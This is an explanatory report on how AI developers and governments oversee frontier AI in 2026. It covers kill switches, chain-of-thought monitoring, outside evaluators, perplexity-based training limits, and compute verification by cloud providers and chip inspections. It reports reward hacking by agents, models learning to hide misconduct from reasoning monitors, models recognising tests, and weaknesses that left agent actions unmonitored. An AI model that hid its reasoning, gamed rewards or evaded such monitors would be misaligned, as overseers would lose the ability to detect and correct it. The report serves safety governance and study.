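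In the September incident, the monitoring system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was a very large improvement on July. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff weren't sure whether to stop it themselves. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

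If the breach counted as critical, the August rules required staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the run within 30 minutes, and staff exceeded that limit by at least an hour and a half. The software had found the problem quickly, but the response was delayed because the stop mechanism failed and people didn't know whose decision it was.

OpenAI announced Control Room in November to fix part of this. A person or a monitoring system can tell it to stop a job, and within 35 seconds the job can get no more output from any model. At 100 tokens a second, one copy of a model could write 3,500 tokens in that time, compared with 900,000 in two and a half hours. Stopping a job this way doesn't depend on the job's own code, which differs between research teams. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request.

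Someone still has to decide to stop the job, and Control Room can't undo what an agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that OpenAI had published no independent performance results and had not revealed how often it had used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

### When reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Much of this monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. An agent is much easier to catch cheating when it has written that it intends to cheat. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how easily such behavior can be detected, and measures it during training and before deployment.

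OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Safety Systems*, the company's list of its safety work, includes the difficulty of monitoring a model's reasoning among the challenges that remained with GPT-6 Astra. This is a problem because monitoring needs to become more reliable as models become more dangerous.

A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen this happen. So when a monitor flags a piece of training work, OpenAI investigates but leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the work in the training data. Its guidelines also say that automated graders shouldn't see the chain of thought.

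The disadvantage is that a model may still earn a reward for the bad behaviour the monitor found. OpenAI can reduce this by repairing the task or changing the grader to detect the cheating from the result, so that later attempts earn nothing. But the repair takes time, and training may strengthen the behaviour in the meantime. Punishing the reasoning, which would look like a quicker solution, could leave the company with the same behaviour and less evidence of it.

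### Outside evaluators

All the evidence so far about how well OpenAI's monitors work comes from OpenAI. Outside evaluators with access to the company's systems could check it. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to try such an arrangement. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and required the computers they used to stay in the building.

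In three weeks, the two outside researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, including some that OpenAI had missed. One weakness could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. They had examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't show how good the expanded version is.

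OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The company could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had been able to note any removal important to their conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but Anthropic's progress is less clear. OpenAI also linked its agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between six technology companies and the US government.

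| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures its monitors may have missed | Chooses its own priorities within that run, with access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
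| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's work comes closest to an outside review of a safety case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can study checkpoints and relevant training data. The one unsuccessful team in Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment lacked this kind of access.

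OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Before using information from conversations with employees, Apollo has to confirm it independently or get OpenAI to attest to it formally, and it can disclose if OpenAI refuses to do so.

Evaluators still have less access than employees. They can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and they can't read its internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this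 kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. AI companies also fear that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, which is reasonable when the same few organisations work for several developers.

METR had wanted a broader survey of misalignment, including internal incidents. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator who studied only the models in September would have missed the confusion over who should stop the run. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, said outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked his colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three over how they shared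 information with outside safety researchers. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees reluctant to speak.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI considers this the first phase and plans more work of the same kind. For now, the terms are most restrictive for the models the public knows least about, those that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish its results about them. If one of these models were far ahead of anything on sale, Transluce might know but couldn't tell the public.

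## A shared limit on training: OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Developers have nearly always kept their models' losses secret, although a jump in ability might show up there first. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki wanted other developers to be similarly open. He also proposed that they agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

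The main measurement would apply to base models, which have finished pretraining but not yet gone through RL. Researchers can forecast a run's final loss fairly well from smaller runs, so a company could see that a planned run would cross a limit and decide not to start it. Tests of hacking or research ability can only be run once there is a model to test.

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's intelligence, and that prompting and reinforcement learning then bring out abilities the base model already has. Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, but every generation can predict text.

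Pachocki worries most about AI improving pretraining. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year before one new model began producing groundbreaking results. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly, because people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. He can imagine a rapid succession of such ideas as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would speed up enough to keep pace.

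### From log-perplexity to perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. For a test text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, the log-perplexity L is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the log-perplexity. If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, L is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61)/3, or 0.80, and the perplexity is 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

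The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. The table assumes base e because Pachocki treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which training software normally calculates with natural logarithms. Lambert uses base 2 in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, which would make GPT-3.5's perplexity 1.99 instead of 2.69 but leave the models in the same order.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
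|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The typical probability is the geometric mean, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated names, so the later gains probably come from the few tokens that depend on understanding what the program does. This would explain why the typical probability rose only from 37% to 47% despite such a large change in ability.

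Pachocki extrapolated the next window from recent progress. It includes a perplexity of 2, but there is no known reason for new abilities to appear there. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

### Comparing one company's models with another's

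Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token even when their models are equally good. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.19 per character on the same text. If one uses tokens that average four characters, its loss per token is 4 × 0.19, or 0.76, the same as that of OpenAI's mathematics model. If the other's tokens average three characters, its loss per token is 0.57, and it would appear to be far beyond Pachocki's next window.

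This also makes a limit easy to evade. With five-character tokens, the same model would have a loss of 0.95 and look little better than GPT-3.5.

Developers could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, since that number doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. If each character takes one byte, as in most English text and code, both models in the example would score 0.19/ln 2, or 0.27 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when he endorsed OpenAI's proposal, according to thezvi.

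The companies would still have to choose the text. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training. A model trained on a lot of similar code will predict that snapshot better than an equally capable model trained mostly on novels. Pachocki himself notes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they trained on. A shared test would also have to stay secret, since a model that had already trained on the text could predict it much better than its general abilities would suggest. Someone all the companies trusted would have to look after it.

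Microsoft has come closest so far to a proper comparison. Using OpenAI's test text and the same tokens, it reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the text a special case.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Pachocki expects developers to find better ways to compare base models once they agree to be open about those models.

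### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that RL can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The scores in the last column come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
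| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places the acceleration in AI capabilities around the time developers began using more RL, more computing power for each answer, and models that reason in writing. A limit based only on pretraining loss would have missed this change, one of the most important in AI since GPT-4.

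Pachocki accepts that reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss, and partly for this reason he wants the limits to include "other measurements". He could also reply that RL only brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. That may be true, but people outside the company have to deal with the finished model, wherever its abilities came from.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe by pushing developers towards heavier use of RL. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anthropic's automated tests have found less misalignment in its larger recent models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, which complicates this comparison.

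He wants to replace a single threshold on loss with a combination of evidence: how capable models are once all their training is done, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would add outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a frontier model to develop the next one.

The companies could use both approaches. A capability index would have caught o3, while loss could reveal an advance in pretraining before anyone knew what to test for. Anthropic's difficulty in assessing Model 2 is a good reason not to rely on capability tests alone. But loss can't establish that a model is safe or truthful. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy.

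### The bend in the curve

In OpenAI's figures, the losses of its released models began to fall unexpectedly fast in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted one straight line to the losses before that break and another to those after it. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

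Going from 0.76 to the next window would take about five or six months at the newer rate, or roughly three years at the older one. The shorter estimate assumes that the new trend, which is based on less than a year of data, continues. Cotra and Denain plotted the models by release date, so a change in how long OpenAI kept its models internal could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

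Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of test text. Another possible problem is that OpenAI changed its tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. That 2024 change can't by itself explain a bend in 2026. But if the new tokens were longer, they would have raised the loss per token and hidden some of the earlier progress, making the bend look sharper than it should.

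If the bend is real, it bears strongly on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. But he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. Because computing power was growing too, the curve can't show that a software feedback loop exists, any more than Anthropic's trends could.

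Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around, and urged other companies to publish theirs. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly right but thought it much better than compute alone, because developers are getting much more out of each unit of compute. For example, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's reply.

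### A limit without a number

Pachocki said to expect new abilities in the 0.68 to 0.70 window. He did not propose that window as the first limit or give a date for one. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, the proposal also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

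Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added a little detail in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that the conditions for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability. They also want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, even if its developers align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

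A complete rule might forbid developers from training a base model below a set number of bits per byte until an independent body confirms that monitors can catch, say, 99% of deliberate violations by models at that level. OpenAI has suggested the type of measurement and the type of condition. The industry would still need to agree on both numbers, the test text and the independent body.

Choosing later limits would be harder, because part of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. If the lowest achievable log-perplexity were 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.60, the same reduction would remove 44%. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach this minimum, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. Equally spaced limits could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

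The companies might also disagree about when a developer had met the condition. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked. But he thinks making separate monitoring models proportionally stronger could still help catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as escapes from a sandbox. Pachocki wants a successor to the current monitors. A developer eager to continue would prefer the easier standard.

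### What the companies have agreed to

OpenAI's proposal followed several months of calls to slow down. In July, AI company employees wrote a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but employees can't bind their companies. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Amodei's plan had three parts: independent evaluators inside each company, cooperation between democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China while the United States kept its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The other two parts depended on governments and rivals.

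On 29 September Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to strengthen their own controls. Trump administration officials met the companies again on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House's statement on the resulting deadlines. By the end of December each company is to hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls that monitor its models' alignment. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls. The statement contains no limit on how capable a model may become.

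Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies are modelling their planned standards body on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates brokers. Brokers generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies intend to go ahead without government oversight. Unless a law or important customers required membership, a developer could avoid an inconvenient limit by leaving the body.

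| Step | What it commits anyone to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Nobody |
| Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic hosts independent evaluators | Anthropic |
| White House accord, September | Six companies hire auditors and set minimum internal controls | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Nothing yet | Its members, if they give it the power |
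| Perplexity limits, November | Nothing until developers agree on them | Undecided |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule, November | Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Anthropic |

Of these, only the 14-day rule directly slows the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay to the company's next pretraining run, because Anthropic is the only source for both the old and new dates.

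Amodei's second essay also calls for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, one of the essay's five principles would require developers to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further, which resembles OpenAI's idea. A law could bind companies that would not sign a voluntary agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed on a common limit by early December. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he rejected loss as a sufficient basis for a limit. Altman suggested that the companies could discuss perplexity in their work under the White House accord. On 4 December executives from several of those companies attended the launch of a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, but the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, according to The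 National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Keeping rivals to the limit

If OpenAI alone stopped at a limit for six months while a rival continued at OpenAI's 2026 rate, the rival's log-perplexity would fall by another 0.08, about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI already makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards.

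American companies also worry about China. Amodei argues that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If policymakers always want a larger lead, they will never consider it safe to slow down.

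ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. Chinese developers learn from American models and copy proven methods, so they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. On these estimates, American companies could probably stop at a limit for about half a year without being overtaken. A longer pause would be riskier, and stolen research or weights could shorten the safe period.

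Any agreement would also need a way to check the numbers. An evaluator could bring a secret test text, watch the company run its model on it, and calculate the loss in bits per byte. This would be fairly easy if the company showed its best model, but a dishonest company could present an older model or a checkpoint saved before the end of training. Evaluators with employee-like access might notice, but a company that never joined the agreement wouldn't have to let them in. That company would still need a very large number of chips to train a frontier model, often chips that belong to someone else.

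## Cloud providers as an outside check on training

A developer that kept evaluators out would still leave records with the cloud provider whose chips it used. The provider has to bill its customers, so it knows how many chips each one used and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these records to check what developers report, much as they use banks' records to find money laundering. Providers would also help protect the data centres and could cut off customers that broke the rules.

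### Who owns the chips

Renting compute is common among frontier developers but far from universal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them had in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100 equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
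| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of their hardware, had 48% of the total. So for about half of this compute, the developer and the owner of the chips were different companies. The share is uncertain because Epoch AI doesn't know exactly how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research and other uses. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

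The arrangements between developers and cloud providers are also changing. Epoch AI notes that xAI owned most of its compute before SpaceX bought the company, and SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. If developers also run the data centres that house such chips, outside providers will see less of their training.

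A regulator would have few companies to deal with. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### What a provider can see

| Information | What it can show | Does the provider normally have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details and login locations | Who the customer is | Yes |
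| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes |
| Power use and network traffic across the cluster | Whether the chips are probably training a model or running one | Yes |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | A closer estimate of the computing done | Sometimes |
| Code, training data and weights | What the customer is building | No |

Heim and colleagues want providers to use this information to determine what kind of work a customer is doing and how much of it. A large pretraining run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks. The chips exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. Commercial providers told the researchers in interviews that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

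Earlier software could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, but its testers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues point out that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

A cloud provider could know when 100,000 chips finished a three-month training run, but not whether the new model could break into a web browser or whether the developer's staff were using it safely. An agent may use about as much power to repair software as to attack another company.

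Even the date of a large run would be useful, though. A provider's records could show roughly when each of the unreleased models of 2026 finished training, which would help outsiders estimate the developers' lead. They could also help confirm OpenAI's two-week pause in August. They would be less help with Anthropic's delay to pretraining, since only Anthropic knows the original date.

Providers might eventually be able to check more without reading a customer's files. Some newer chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can prove which program it ran without revealing the program or its data. A developer could use one to prove that it had run a particular safety test. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated this technique for ordinary commercial use.

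### Counting the operations in a training run

A provider can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve, and the time. For 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The last figure is the number of seconds in a day. Utilisation is higher here than the 10% in the first section because training keeps chips busier than generating text does.

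The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify the models that need the most scrutiny, and California's law on frontier models uses 10^26. This run would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in 29. By the end, it would have used 31 times the European threshold and about three times the Californian one.

The estimate depends heavily on utilisation, which a provider can't determine from a bill. At 30% utilisation the total is 2.3×10^26 operations, and at 50% it is 3.9×10^26. The difference is large enough for another training run above California's threshold. Measuring utilisation would narrow the range. A provider can still use the bill to rule out customers who rented too few chips to have done the training on them.

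A provider can learn very little about its largest customers' training from the bill alone. OpenAI's entire estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could do 10^26 operations in about 40 hours at 40% utilisation. A provider therefore has to know how OpenAI divided its chips among different jobs.

### What a threshold on one run misses

Better methods steadily reduce the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 3.1×10^26 operations to train now will take about 10^26 next year. Just over three years from now, it will fall below the European threshold too. If AI made algorithmic research ten times faster, that first threefold drop would take about five weeks instead of a year. A fixed threshold would therefore go out of date fastest during a software feedback loop, when outsiders would most need the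 warning.

By Kaplan's figures, a cloud provider looking only for training runs of 10^26 operations would already have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count because it doesn't have to happen in one place. Copies of a model can attempt tasks in several data centres and send the results to wherever the developer updates the weights. If five providers split a programme of 3×10^26 operations equally, each would count only 6×10^25. Much of the work would also look like inference to a provider, because the copies would be writing text and code.

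A law can count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, but someone then has to link the jobs at all five providers. Heim and colleagues suggest recording how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it has done. A customer with enough chips for a frontier run would then stand out even if it moved to another provider before reaching the threshold.

A training threshold might not cover internal use at all. The 50,000 copies described in the first section perform 10^19 operations a second, or about 8×10^25 in 90 days. Even if a law counted inference as training, they would stay below California's threshold for almost four months while doing the work of a very large research staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models gain more from the computing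 they use to answer each request.

However, providers measure the data that enters and leaves a cluster. A lot of inference with very little customer traffic would suggest that a company was using a model mainly for its own work. The provider still couldn't tell AI research from drug research, so it couldn't enforce Anthropic's 14-day rule.

### Checking a run from the chips themselves

A provider has to infer what a customer did from power and traffic. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to get stronger evidence from the chips. Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model of 2022. The scheme has six main steps:

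1. Governments keep a register of AI chips, following each one from the factory to its current owner.
2. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights then in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if any of the weights did.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights from various stages. It gives inspectors only hashes of this transcript.
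4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register. They check the serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript that led to those weights. On a small, sealed cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors' software repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks that the results match.
6. The software then checks the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on operations or a ban on certain training data. The inspectors never see the data or the weights.

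Random sampling means that inspectors need to examine only a small fraction of the chips. Suppose that a share q of all registered chips takes part in a forbidden run. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, so over 30 days a chip has a 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, chance of recording at least one. If inspectors examine s chips, the chance that they miss the run is

(1 − 0.95q)^s

If a training run uses 100,000 of 10 million chips, or 1%, checking about 240 chips gives a 90% chance of catching it. For a run on 1,000 chips, the same chance would require about 24,000 checks. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could find a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in a world with 10 million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

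Much of the design still depends on solving open problems. Researchers have defeated earlier methods of checking a transcript, and Shavit leaves open how to make one that is both efficient and hard to evade. In some kinds of RL, the model produces its own training data during training, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. Many chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features, and owners may not be able to add them.

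The inspections might also come too late, because Shavit's figures are for finding a run within 30 days of its end. If research were moving at ten times the normal pace, the developer could make another ten months' worth of algorithmic progress in that time. Inspectors could aim to catch runs before they finished, but they would have to look for smaller runs and examine more chips.

### What researchers have built and tested since

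*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence that countries could use to check one another's compliance. The three technical sources are security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Ideally each could reveal a violation on its own, so a country that defeated one could still be caught by the rest.

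Baker and colleagues think the three methods that rely on people could be ready soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff. They expect that a determined country could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

Three studies from 2026 tested whether measurements can distinguish training from other computing work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use. Its software identified training correctly 98.2% of the time across 1,404 runs, none of which used more than eight chips. The method suits a cloud provider, which controls the machines its customer rents. It works less well for checking the owner of a data centre, who might be able to falsify the readings.

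A sensor outside the chip avoids that weakness. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work, using a probe attached to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one power meter could detect training in a whole building. During ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. An operator could hide training from some of these checks, but rarely for a whole day and only by using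 much more compute.

The meter wrongly flagged 1% of five-minute periods without a main training run. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre with no such run would cause about three false alarms a day if inspectors acted on every flag. Combining a day's readings would avoid most of these. But the method detects chips working in step, so it may be less useful for reinforcement learning in which each copy of the model spends most of its time on its own task.

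| Method | How far the work has got | Whom an inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chips | Tests on up to eight chips, by Rahman and Tajdari | Whoever controls the chips |
| Probe on one chip's power supply | Test on one chip, by Gargiulo | Whoever secures the probe |
| Power meter for a building | Simulation, by Kimpson and colleagues | Whoever secures the meter |
| Snapshots of weights | Design, by Shavit | The chipmaker, with physical inspections as a check |
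| Devices that read traffic between chips | Early designs | The device's makers, after both sides have examined it |

None of these studies shows that a method works on a real frontier training run. Testing that would require access to a large cluster, which a cloud provider could offer without waiting for a treaty.

All of these methods also require inspectors to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous training needs less compute. New chips are easier to track because they pass through very few factories.

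Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. A site just under that size, running at 40% utilisation, could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months. Sales records would help close this gap, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

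### The American plan for cloud providers

The United States nearly gave cloud providers part of this job. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It also required owners of computing clusters to report any with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, which is equal to the peak speed of the 100,000 chips in the earlier calculation. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers that trained powerful models.

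In January 2024, the department proposed rules that would require providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that providers would also have to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. A provider couldn't avoid the reporting duty by deliberately ignoring signs of such a deal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the proposal left the Secretary of Commerce to decide how large a model had to be to count.

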